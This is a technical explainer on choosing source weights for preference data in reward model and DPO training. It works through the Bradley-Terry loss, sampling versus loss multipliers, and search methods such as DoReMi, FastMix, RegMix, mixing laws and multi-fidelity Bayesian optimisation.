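# Automated search for the weights of preference data sources in reward model and preference training

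## Preference data mixtures and what a search over them optimises

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to train chat models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to choose among several candidate answers. To build a reward model, they need preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. The pairs usually come from several sources, such as paid annotators, visitors to a public website, and a language model acting as judge. The resulting datasets differ in subject, size and reliability, so developers have to decide how much weight to give each one.

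Researchers have already automated the choice of data proportions for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of ordinary text. DoReMi, RegMix and data mixing laws use small models to find the proportions, and developers then use them to train the large model. Researchers have recently begun to try this on preference data. Its value depends on whether proportions found with a small model also work for a larger one, which researchers have tested many times in pretraining but rarely with preference data. The answer also depends on what the search optimises, which is less obvious for preference pairs than for text.

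### The loss on a preference pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe for a reward model. Take a language model that has already gone through fine-tuning, put a linear layer on top that outputs one number, and adjust the whole until the preferred response in each pair tends to score higher. The link between scores and labels is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns a difference in score into a probability:

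P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is minus the log of that probability:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the preferred response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.731 and the loss is about 0.313. If the scores are equal, each response has a 0.5 probability of being preferred and the loss is about 0.693. If the two scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.313.

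Under this loss, a source full of pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin will change the model little, even at a large weight. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.27 at a difference of 1 and under 0.05 at a difference of 3.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It replaces the reward model's score with the log ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained, π, to its probability under a frozen reference model, π_ref. The reference is usually a copy of the same model from before preference training.

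loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the score, where the positive constant β controls how far the model can move from the reference. The same scheme for weighting sources can therefore work for both reward model training and preference training. Preference training produces the chat model directly, whereas a reward model still has to be used to train another model.

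### A search on two levels

With k sources, a mixture is a list of k shares w₁, …, w_k, none of them negative, which sum to one. These shares are the mixture weights. The set of all possible mixtures is a simplex: a line segment for two sources, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four, with training on a single source at each corner. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, write the search for the best point as a problem with two levels. It carries over to preference pairs almost unchanged:

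- Inner level: θ(w) = the model parameters that minimise w₁·(average loss on source 1) + … + w_k·(average loss on source k)
- Outer level: w* = the point w on the simplex for which θ(w) does best on the target set

The target set consists of held-out pairs or tasks that represent what the developer wants. The inner level takes the most compute, because each evaluation of the outer objective requires a whole training run.

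No real run reaches the exact minimum, either, so *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inner minimum with a training procedure A(w, θ₀, T), which starts from parameters θ₀ and runs for T steps. A includes the architecture, the optimiser and its settings. The best weights therefore depend on the training procedure, which explains the difficulty with small models. A larger model changes A and therefore the outer problem, so its best weights may or may not be close to those for the small model.

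Driss and colleagues optimise example weights, which are finer-grained than mixture weights. They give each preference pair its own non-negative multiplier and train on the weighted sum of the losses. Their main set of 155,577 human preferences therefore has 155,577 unknowns, whereas a mixture of five sources has four, since the fifth share follows from the rest. Mixture weights are the special case in which all pairs from a source share one multiplier. Example weights can exclude the bad pairs within a useful source, which mixture weights cannot do, and a finding about one kind of weight need not hold for the other.

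### Three ways to apply a weight

A developer can apply the chosen shares in several ways. The training program can use them as sampling probabilities, picking a source at random according to the shares and then a pair from that source. It can instead sample pairs in proportion to the sizes of the sources and use loss multipliers to give each source more or less weight. The developer can also copy the pairs of a small source several times in the training file. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, uses repetition for supervised fine-tuning and includes all the software engineering data three times in the blend.

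Suppose source A has 80,000 pairs, source B has 10,000, and the budget is 90,000 draws. Sampling in proportion to size gives A 89% of the draws and B 11%, and the model trains on every pair once. Now give the two sources equal weight. Each gets 45,000 draws. Every B pair then comes up 4.5 times on average, while at least 35,000 of the A pairs, about 44%, never come up at all. (This supposes that the program goes through A without putting pairs back. If it does put them back, some A pairs come up twice and about 57% go unused.)

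| Scheme | Draws | Uses of each A pair | Uses of each B pair | Multiplier on A | Multiplier on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 90,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weight by sampling | 90,000 | 0.56 on average | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weight by loss multiplier | 90,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| Equal weight by copying B, all of A kept | 160,000 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The expected gradient points in the same direction under all three equal-weight schemes. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that sampling and multiplying are equivalent when each update uses the full data, but differ when each update uses a small random batch, as in nearly all training. Multipliers make the updates noisier because a rare pair's gradient is multiplied by a large factor. In the example, if gradients from A and B are about equally large, the mean squared gradient of a single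 draw with multipliers is 0.5²/(8/9) + 0.5²/(1/9), or about 2.5, times what it is under sampling.

Li and colleagues measured the effect in machine translation, pairing English–Czech (56 million sentence pairs) with English–Romanian (600,000). The variance of the gradient norm was 2.25 with multipliers and 0.62 with sampling. Sampling converged faster at every setting they tried, but heavy sampling of Romanian alongside French made the model overfit the Romanian data before it had converged on the French. An earlier paper, *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020), also attributes the advantage of sampling to the random batches. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) point out that multipliers can also waste computation in DPO. If every batch holds equal numbers of examples from each source, a source with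 a multiplier near zero takes as much computing as the others and contributes almost nothing.

The word "uniform" can be confusing because it is used in two ways. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, uniform sampling gives every source the same share of training, so B in the example gets half. Corrado and colleagues use "uniform weighting" for a multiplier of one on every pair, which amounts to sampling sources in proportion to their size, so B gets a ninth.

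### What is different about preference data

Preference datasets are much smaller than language-modelling corpora. The multilingual web corpus that Li and colleagues use has 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili, the smallest language they selected. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 40,476 samples in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and 9,125 in its predecessor. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* was trained on 82,000 pairs, including about 10,000 from that predecessor and 36,000 from HelpSteer3 after ties were removed. The team generated the rest, about 36,000 by subtraction. Drawing 82,000 pairs equally from the three sources would use each pair in the smallest source about 2.7 times on average.

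That would matter less if reward models could be trained on repeated data without harm, but they are usually trained for about one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that Bradley-Terry models overfit beyond one epoch, and *Nemotron-Cascade* also found one epoch better than longer schedules. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) offers an explanation with a toy case. Response 1 has a true score of 1, responses 2 and 3 have true scores of 0, and the data compare 1 with 2 a thousand times but 1 with 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison favours response 3 with probability 0.27. Whichever response it favours, the loss on it keeps falling however far the model widens the score gap in that direction, so a model that trains long enough becomes certain because of one noisy label. A small source with many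 rarely compared responses is prone to this kind of overfitting, and a high weight on the source makes it happen sooner.

The one-epoch rule is not firm. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models for *REWARDBENCH 2*, a reward model benchmark, and eight of the eighteen best had trained for two epochs. For DPO, *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that two epochs worked better than one or three. These results also concern passes through a whole dataset, and 4.5 passes through a ninth of it might do less harm, or a different kind of harm. Still, keeping to one pass rules out most of the simplex. With 90,000 draws and no repeats, the only mixture available in the example is the proportional one. Equal weights without repeats would allow at most 20,000 draws and leave seven eighths of A unused. Chen and colleagues describe a compromise from pretraining, UniMax, which spreads the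 draws evenly up to a cap on repeats. With a cap of two passes, B could supply at most 22% of the 90,000 draws. A search over preference mixtures that ignores repetition is therefore partly a search for how much overfitting is possible before the score on the target set suffers.

Reward models can memorise details of the pairs they train on, which is a further reason for care. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same one-billion-parameter model on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They then compared the model's confidence on each pair with and without training on it. Training on a pair raised confidence most when the pair was easy, meaning that annotators had seen a wide gap in quality. The model also learned quirks of the dataset, such as which chatbot had written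 a response or, in one case, which recruitment wave the annotator belonged to. Extra passes through a small source may well increase this sort of learning, though the study examined which pairs a model memorises, not the effect of repeating them.

Preference labels are also noisy. Driss and colleagues list spam, bot responses, inconsistent judgements and differences of taste as causes, and add that language models introduce their own labelling errors. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to rate each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three ratings that agreed best, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Few sources are filtered this way. Even in their data, labels for general, science and code prompts cluster around "better", while those for multilingual prompts cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two annotation companies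 trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Weighting a source therefore also weights its annotators' habits, a effect with no close counterpart in plain text.

Preference training also differs from pretraining in that most of what the model knows comes from the starting model rather than the data mixture. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct beat ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models at judging mathematics, with no clear trend by data source. The starting model's influence complicates the use of small models for the search, since small and large starting models may lack different abilities. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that smaller reward models were influenced more by the style of a response and larger ones more by its overall quality, which would give a style-heavy source different effects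 at different sizes. However, Verhoeven and colleagues repeated part of their study with a larger model of the same family and found that their memorisation measures were strongly correlated across the two. Neither of these last two studies tested mixture weights.

Finally, the goal of the search is further from the training loss than in pretraining, where searches commonly minimise held-out loss, the same quantity that training minimises. A reward model's developer wants either accuracy on new pairs or a good policy, the chat model that RLHF produces. Accuracy is easier to measure than policy quality but predicts it imperfectly. When Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. They then trained policies with 17 reward models and found that scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good policies, as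 long as the reward model came from the same lineage as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. Otherwise, the policy could be much worse even with a top-scoring reward model. A search that raised accuracy from 60 to 65 might therefore make no difference that a user would notice.

The target set can also be flawed. Wang and colleagues note that in RewardBench, for years the most popular benchmark, preferred answers to mathematics problems put the result in a box and rejected ones put it after a heading. An automated search using this benchmark would reward whichever source taught the model to prefer boxed results. The two-level formulation leaves the choice of target open. Driss and colleagues stress that the outer objective can be any differentiable function of the trained model, and in one experiment they train with the Bradley-Terry loss but choose weights by how well the reward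 model ranks whole chatbots.

### Trial and error by hand

With two sources, a developer can try eleven mixtures in steps of ten percentage points and pick the best. The same grid has 66 points for three sources, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten, and each point requires a training run. If the goal is a good policy, each point also needs a round of RLHF. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team remarks that RLHF adds variance, so close contenders would need several runs each. Changing one source at a time takes fewer runs but misses cases where the right share of one source depends on the share of another. Corrado and colleagues add that the search has to be repeated, since companies release models regularly and both the datasets and the product requirements change between releases. In practice, developers test a handful of mixtures that look sensible and keep the best one. Automated methods try to cover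 far more of the possible mixtures with the same compute, either by making each trial run small or by predicting the results of runs instead of carrying them out.

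## How the search methods from pretraining work

Pretraining researchers have found two ways to avoid most of the trial runs. DoReMi and FastMix use the losses or gradients of a single small proxy model to adjust the weights as it trains. RegMix, the data mixing laws and ADMIRE-BayesOpt train proxies on a sample of mixtures and fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the results for all the others with little compute. Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction in their survey, and note that methods of the DoReMi type assume that a mixture which ranks high on the proxy will rank high on the final model. RegMix depends on the same assumption. Most of these algorithms would run on preference pairs if the Bradley-Terry loss replaced the usual language-modelling loss, but that doesn't establish whether the assumption would hold.

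In the formulas, h_i is the share of source i, L_i is the loss on that source and θ stands for the model's parameters.

### DoReMi

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) searches for good weights for a pretraining corpus without choosing any downstream tasks in advance. It gives more weight to sources with high excess loss, which is the proxy model's loss minus a reference model's loss on the same text. The excess is large where the reference model has learned material that the proxy has not yet learned. The proxy's loss alone may be high only because the text is unpredictable, in which case more of it will not help. Both models have a high loss on such text, so the excess is small.

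The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a small reference model on some starting weights, for instance shares proportional to the sizes of the sources.
2. Start training a proxy model of the same size. At each step, draw a batch in which every source has an equal share, and compute the excess loss λ_i of each source, counting as zero any token that the proxy predicts better than the reference model does.
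3. Replace each weight h_i with h_i · exp(η λ_i), divide by the total so that the weights sum to one, and blend in a small fraction c of equal weights.
4. Update the proxy's parameters on the batch, using the new weights as loss multipliers.
5. After the last step, average the weights over the whole run, and train the final model on data sampled in those proportions.

Xie and colleagues set η to 1 and c to 0.001 and did little tuning of either. If two sources start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, one update moves the weights to 0.55 and 0.45. After ten updates with the same excess losses, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Averaging the weights over the run smooths out these swings.

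This is group DRO, training that keeps shifting weight to the group with the worst loss, applied to excess loss. The objective is

min over θ, max over h, of Σ_i h_i [ L_i(θ) − L_i(θ_ref) ]

where θ_ref are the reference model's parameters. For a fixed θ, the maximum puts all the weight on the source with the largest excess loss.

If the reference model reached the exact minimum of its training loss under the starting weights, those weights would already be a solution to DoReMi's objective. No model of the same size could have a lower weighted average loss under those weights, so none could beat the reference model on every source at once. The lowest possible worst-case excess loss would therefore be zero, which the reference model itself would achieve. In practice, training stops well short of the minimum, and DoReMi's weights largely reflect which sources the proxy model was slow to learn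 during training. The paper's results fit this reading. On the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains, DoReMi's weights lowered the final model's loss on every domain compared with the default weights, which could not have happened if the baseline model had been at its minimum.

The output also depends on the starting weights, so Xie and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure, starting each round from the previous round's result, until no weight changes by more than 0.001. On GLaM, an eight-domain corpus, this took three rounds, and the share of filtered web pages went from 44% to 51% and stayed there. On the Pile, they ran one round with 280-million-parameter models, which raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from ArXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. The two small training runs used 8% as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter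 model that used the resulting weights.

With preference data, the rule that counts negative excess as zero would apply to pairs instead of tokens, because the Bradley-Terry loss is a single number per pair. If a source's labels are coin flips, neither model can predict them, and the average excess is about zero, as it should be. But if the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher than the reference model's on half of the pairs and 0.2 lower on the other half, the rule raises the average from zero to 0.1, and the worthless source gains weight. Text has the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree than a source full of disputed judgements. Corrado and colleagues use a version of excess loss for DPO in AutoMixAlign, one of the few methods designed for preference mixtures.

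### FastMix

DoReMi does not use a target set, so a developer who cares mostly about mathematics, for example, cannot optimize the weights for it. *FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights by gradient descent on a target loss, using one proxy model and no reference model.

They begin by treating the shares as loss multipliers instead of sampling probabilities. This makes the updates noisier, as Li and colleagues found, but a multiplier appears in the formula for the parameter update, so one can take the derivative with respect to it. One step of training with learning rate η gives

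θ′ = θ − η Σ_i h_i ∇L_i(θ)

The new parameters θ′ depend on h_i only through the term η h_i ∇L_i(θ). By the chain rule, the effect of h_i on the target loss after the step is

∂L_target(θ′) / ∂h_i = −η ∇L_target(θ′) · ∇L_i(θ)

The dot product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on source i also lowers the target loss. The derivative is then negative, and gradient descent raises the source's weight. In a model with two parameters and a target gradient of (1, 0), a source with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 and gains weight. A source with gradient (−1, 3) has a dot product of −1 and loses weight, even though its gradient is larger. The update can make shares negative or change their sum from one, so a program has to correct for both.

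FastMix alternates between a number of ordinary training steps and one update of the weights, and it returns the weights from the last update. An earlier method, DoGE, used nearly the same dot product in 2023. DoGE puts the dot product into an exponentiated update like DoReMi's and averages the weights over the run, according to *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which places several mixing methods in one mathematical framework.

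The derivative covers only one step ahead, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge makes the search greedy and sensitive to noise. They also observed that some sources mattered early in training while others became the most important only much later, which is a problem for a method that must choose one fixed mixture. Covering several steps would require storing or re-estimating all the steps in between, and they found the approximations unstable. Driss and colleagues instead differentiate through the whole training run, using what they call metagradients, and apply the result to reward models.

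Another limit is that the target must be differentiable. Accuracy is not, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged. Tan and colleagues tried to estimate gradients of such metrics by perturbing the weights, and report that the search rarely converged. They recommend a smooth substitute, such as the loss on worked answers to the benchmark's questions. Reward models are convenient here because the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs is a natural substitute for accuracy on the same pairs, but the quality of a policy after RLHF has no such substitute.

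FastMix adds a small penalty on uneven weights to keep the search from putting nearly all the weight on a few sources. However, Tan and colleagues say that such penalties did little in their industrial work, and that a hard cap on repetition, such as three times a source's original size, was more reliable. Like the cap in UniMax, a repetition cap would suit small preference sources.

In the pretraining experiment, FastMix took 1.3 GPU-hours and RegMix took 720.5, about 550 times as much. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of proxy models. RegMix trained 512, at about 1.4 GPU-hours each, so a FastMix run takes about as much compute as a single proxy run of that size.

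### RegMix

*REGMIX* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of a mixture as an ordinary regression problem. Each training run gives one data point, with each domain's share of the mixture as the inputs and the result on the target as the output. The experiments used 17 domains of the Pile, with loss on held-out web text as the target.

The mixtures have to cover the range of possible domain shares without requiring data that does not exist. Liu and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of shares that sum to one. They set its average to each domain's actual share of the tokens and control the spread with a scaling factor between 0.1 and 5. A domain with a quarter of the tokens gets a quarter of the mixture on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 at a factor of 0.1 and 0.18 at a factor of 5. The lower factor therefore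 produces many mixtures dominated by one domain, while the higher factor produces more balanced ones.

RegMix trains 512 models of one million parameters, each on a billion tokens from a different mixture, and fits a regression to the results. A million predictions take less than ten seconds on a CPU, so the program can score a huge number of simulated mixtures. The final model trains on the average of the 100 mixtures with the best predicted results, which makes the choice less sensitive to errors in any single prediction.

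Liu and colleagues tried two kinds of regression. Ridge regression predicts the loss as a weighted sum of the domain shares, with a penalty on large coefficients. LightGBM adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, so it can represent nonlinear effects and interactions between domains. They tested both on 256 mixtures held out from fitting, again using one-million-parameter models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.90 for ridge regression and 0.98 for LightGBM.

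Despite its correlation of 0.90, a linear surrogate is poorly suited to choosing a mixture. A linear function on a simplex always has a minimum at a corner, so the best mixture it predicts consists of one source, unless several sources tie exactly, in which case mixtures of them are equally good. Averaging the top 100 mixtures can produce a blend, but the surrogate still predicts that a single source is best. Decision trees avoid this problem but need many data points.

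For a fixed training budget, using more proxy models improved predictions more than training each one for longer. Results from 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than those from 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each, and training a model beyond about 0.25 billion tokens added little. Liu and colleagues estimate that all 512 runs together took about 2% of the computation used to train a single one-billion-parameter model.

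A developer of reward models cannot copy this design directly, because a reward model starts from a language model that can already interpret the responses, and a million-parameter model is too small for that. Tan and colleagues had the same problem when they compared methods for supervised fine-tuning. The smallest suitable proxy had about 1.5 billion parameters, and they could train only 64 of them for RegMix and the same number for CLIMB, a 2025 successor that trains its proxies in rounds and narrows the search region after each.

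### Data mixing laws

With few runs, it helps to know in advance the shape of the curve relating loss to the data mixture. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula with as few coefficients as possible. They first trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of code and web text. For each domain, they subtracted a constant from the loss and plotted the logarithm of the remainder against the domain's share. The points fell on a straight line, so the loss decays exponentially toward that constant as the share grows.

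For more than two domains several formulas fit that description. Ye and colleagues compared four of them on 32 mixtures of code, books and web text, fitting on 24 and testing on 8. Two of the formulas predicted well, and they kept the one with fewer coefficients:

L_i = c_i + k_i exp( Σ_j t_ij h_j )

Here c_i is the part of the loss on source i that changing the mixture cannot remove, and k_i scales the part that the mixture affects. The coefficient t_ij is negative if training on source j lowers the loss on source i and positive if it raises it. On held-out mixtures, the average error for code was 0.037, compared with 0.876 for guessing the midpoint of the observed range.

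The t_ij make the law easier to interpret than a set of decision trees. On the Pile, most t_ij with i ≠ j were near zero, though training on dialogue helped performance on internet text, and training on code and mathematics hurt performance on prose. DoReMi has no such cross terms. Its interaction matrix in the Aioli framework is diagonal, so each source's weight responds only to that source's own excess loss.

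The search for a mixture fits one formula per source in the target set, adds the formulas up with weights that express how much each source matters, and minimises the sum over the simplex. With k sources, each formula has k + 2 coefficients, but one is redundant because the shares sum to one. The Aioli paper by Chen and colleagues therefore gives k + 1 as the minimum number of runs, though noise makes more runs advisable.

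### A worked example with two sources

Suppose that a developer has two preference sources, trains a reward model on several mixtures and fits the exponential law to the held-out Bradley-Terry losses. With h as the share of source 1, the invented result is

L_1 = 0.45 + 0.20 exp(−3h)

L_2 = 0.50 + 0.15 exp(−4(1 − h))

Each source helps only with its own held-out pairs, and source 2 does so at a faster rate per unit of share. If both count equally, the developer minimises the average, 0.475 + 0.10 exp(−3h) + 0.075 exp(−4(1 − h)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

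0.30 exp(−3h) = 0.30 exp(−4(1 − h))

The factors of 0.30 cancel, so 3h = 4 − 4h and h = 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Share of source 1 | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.503 | 0.5764 |
| 1/2 | 0.495 | 0.520 | 0.5075 |
| 4/7 | 0.486 | 0.527 | 0.5065 |
| 8/9 | 0.464 | 0.596 | 0.5300 |
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.650 | 0.5550 |

The best mixture lowers the loss by only about 0.001 compared with equal weights. This raises the geometric mean of the probabilities the reward model assigns to the correct labels from 0.6020 to 0.6026. The developer would have trouble detecting such a small gain. If the losses on individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the average over 2,000 held-out pairs has a standard error of about 0.011, roughly ten times the gain. Comparing both models on the same pairs would reduce the noise considerably.

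Avoiding a bad mixture matters much more. If source 1 held eight ninths of all pairs, sampling in proportion to size would be 0.0235 worse than the best mixture. A linear surrogate would do worse still, because a straight line fitted to the five averages in the table slopes gently downwards and so selects source 1 alone, which is 0.048 worse than the best mixture.

The loss curve is flat around its minimum, and any share between about 0.50 and 0.64 gives a loss within 0.001 of the best. Small errors in the search therefore raise the loss very little, including errors that come from using a small model. Suppose the final model learns source 1 faster than the proxy did, with exp(−5h) in place of exp(−3h). The best share for the final model is then 0.50, but using the proxy's recommendation of 0.57 raises its loss by only 0.0009. The best weights can thus change with model size while the old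 ones remain usable, so comparing two lists of weights is not very informative without the difference in loss between them.

The choice of target can move the best mixture much further. If source 1 makes up 80% of the target set, its best share of the mixture rises from 0.57 to 0.77.

Poorly chosen weights can do more harm in real mixtures, but equal weights have proved hard to beat in pretraining too. The Aioli paper compared earlier methods on six combinations of text sources, using models of 160 million parameters. No method consistently beat giving every source an equal share, and the worst result was 6.9 points higher in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than equal shares. The methods fell short because they set the coefficients in their formulas badly, even though the linear and exponential forms could fit the measured losses closely. Aioli re-estimates the coefficients during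 the final run from the losses seen so far and adjusts the mixture accordingly, so it needs no separate search.

### Laws that include model size

The exponential law describes one model size and one amount of training. To reach larger models, Ye and colleagues apply three laws in turn. For each sampled mixture, they extrapolate the loss of several small models to longer training, and then from those models to the size of the final model. They then fit the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. This multiplies the number of runs. *Chameleon* (2025), which proposes its own method that uses a single proxy model and needs less compute, counts 20 mixtures at each of four proxy sizes, or 80 runs. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also notes that extrapolation requires extra samples, and proposes a law that includes model size from the start.

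Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, had already combined everything in one formula. Their additive law predicts the loss on a target from the shares, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + 1 / (Σ_i C_i h_i^γ_i) + A / N^α + B / D^β

The last two terms are the usual scaling law for language models, in which loss falls as a power of model size and of the amount of data. The second term is the mixture's contribution, where C_i and γ_i describe how useful each source is for the target and how that usefulness grows with the source's share of the mixture. With k sources, the law has 5 + 2k coefficients.

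In this formula, N and D appear in separate terms from the shares. A larger model has a lower loss on every mixture, by the same amount, and the best mixture never changes. Anyone who uses the additive law has thus assumed that weights transfer perfectly. Shukor and colleagues also propose a joint law, in which A and B depend on the shares:

A = (Σ_i C_i^A h_i)^γ_A and B = (Σ_i C_i^B h_i)^γ_B

The superscripts A and B on C are labels, not powers. Under the joint law, some mixtures benefit more than others from a larger model or more data, and the best shares depend on both. The joint law has 5 + 4k coefficients, or 37 for eight sources. It always fits the training runs at least as well as the additive law, because the additive law is a special case of it. With very few runs, however, the additive law predicts slightly better because it has fewer coefficients to estimate.

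Shukor and colleagues fit their formula by minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so that a few odd runs do not dominate. The fit has many local minima, so they search among them with repeated random jumps. They then find the best shares by mirror descent, multiplying each share by exp(−step size × derivative) and rescaling. DoReMi uses the same kind of update, but here it runs on the fitted formula and needs no training.

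They found that about 10 mixtures were enough for three or four sources and about 20 for six or eight. If the law is to cover model size, the developer trains each mixture at several sizes, so there are more runs than mixtures. Their main language-model experiment used far more mixtures than the minimum, and its small runs together took about four times as much computation as the 7-billion-parameter run that tested the predictions.

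Both laws assume an unlimited supply of data from every source, so neither accounts for repetition. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic for scarce, high-quality data. At a share of one half, the additive law would predict the same benefit from a source of 9,000 preference pairs whether the model saw each pair once or five times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) adds the size of a scarce source to the formula and solves for its best share within a given training budget. A formula that treated tokens from all sources alike failed completely in the paper's tests. A law that accounts for the size of a scarce source seems a better starting point for preference mixtures, though the evidence for it comes from pretraining.

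The formulas are curve fits, and a curve that fits small models may not fit large ones. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, try to derive the behaviour from simpler assumptions. They suppose that all domains share common, basic skills and that each also has a long tail of rare, specialised ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills, so giving one domain a higher weight leads the model to learn more of that domain's rare skills and fewer from other domains. This would explain why the loss on one source depends on the shares of all the others. A model also learns a skill with less noise the more often it sees it, which shifts the best mixture towards domains that are hard to learn. Model size matters in this account because it determines how strongly skills compete for room. A reward model built on a pretrained language model already has many of the basic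 skills, so it is unclear how much competition remains.

### Bayesian optimisation with several model sizes

RegMix and the mixing laws fix all their mixtures before the first result comes in, so some runs test mixtures that the early results would have ruled out. Bayesian optimisation chooses one run at a time, using the results so far. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data mixtures and also lets the program choose the model size. This is called multi-fidelity optimisation because small models take less compute but give less faithful results.

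The surrogate is a Gaussian process. Instead of a fixed formula, it assumes that similar mixtures have correlated scores, and for any untried mixture it returns a predicted score and a standard deviation. The standard deviation is small near past runs and large far away from them. The assumed covariance between a run with mixture h on a model of size s and a run with mixture h′ on a model of size s′ is

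λ · exp( −‖h − h′‖² / 2ℓ² ) · [ c + (1 − s)^(1+δ) (1 − s′)^(1+δ) ]

The exponential factor falls as the mixtures move apart, at a rate set by the length ℓ. The factor in square brackets relates the model sizes, with s rescaled to run from 0 for the smallest model to 1 for the largest. The program estimates λ, ℓ, c and δ from the runs so far, along with the level of noise. If K is the matrix of covariances among past runs, k the list of covariances between those runs and a new candidate, y the list of past scores and v the noise variance, then (with a prior mean of zero)

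predicted score = kᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

variance = (candidate's own prior variance) − kᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k

The constant c determines how strongly results from the smallest and largest models are correlated. For the same mixture, the bracket equals c + 1 between two runs of the smallest model, and c between two runs of the largest or one of each. The correlation between smallest and largest is therefore √(c / (c + 1)), which is 0.71 for c = 1 and 0.95 for c = 9. Provided that the program has some large runs to learn from, it estimates how informative the small runs are and relies on them accordingly, so it does not have to assume that weights transfer.

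An acquisition function then scores every candidate for the next run. With one model size, Chen and colleagues use expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, with any failure to beat it counted as zero. If the best accuracy so far is 0.70, a candidate with a predicted accuracy of 0.71 and almost no uncertainty has an expected improvement of 0.010. Another with a predicted accuracy of 0.69 and a standard deviation of 0.04 has an expected improvement of 0.0115, so the program tries it first, even though its predicted accuracy is lower.

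When the search can use several model sizes, the acquisition function measures how much a run would reduce the uncertainty about the best achievable score, divided by the GPU-hours the run takes. The program therefore chooses a small model whenever it gives more information per GPU-hour. In the experiments, it used almost only the smallest models for roughly the first 12% of the search, then mixed sizes, and finished mostly with the largest. At the end, the program recommends the mixture with the highest predicted score for the final model.

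The test data came from supervised fine-tuning on 17 datasets, and Chen and colleagues released all 460 runs: 256 at 0.5 billion parameters, 128 at 3 billion and 76 at 7 billion. The search program chose among these mixtures and looked up their results instead of training new models. The search over several model sizes found the best mixture in about 5,650 minutes of training time, less than half of what the same method needed with one size. Looking up results is a fair way to compare search strategies with little compute, but the "best mixture" was only the best of the 76 available at 7 billion parameters, and a search over the whole simplex might be harder.

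### What each method needs

| Method | Runs in the search | Reference model | Gradient of the target | Target set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 2 per round | Yes | No | No, but starting weights |
| FastMix | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| RegMix | 512 tiny ones originally; 64 in a fine-tuning test | No | No | Yes |
| Exponential law | At least k + 1 mixtures; 20 at each of 4 sizes to extrapolate | No | No | Yes, with a loss for each part |
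| Additive or joint law | About 10 to 20 mixtures, at several sizes | No | No | Yes, measured by loss |
| ADMIRE-BayesOpt | As many as the budget allows, one after another | No | No | Yes |

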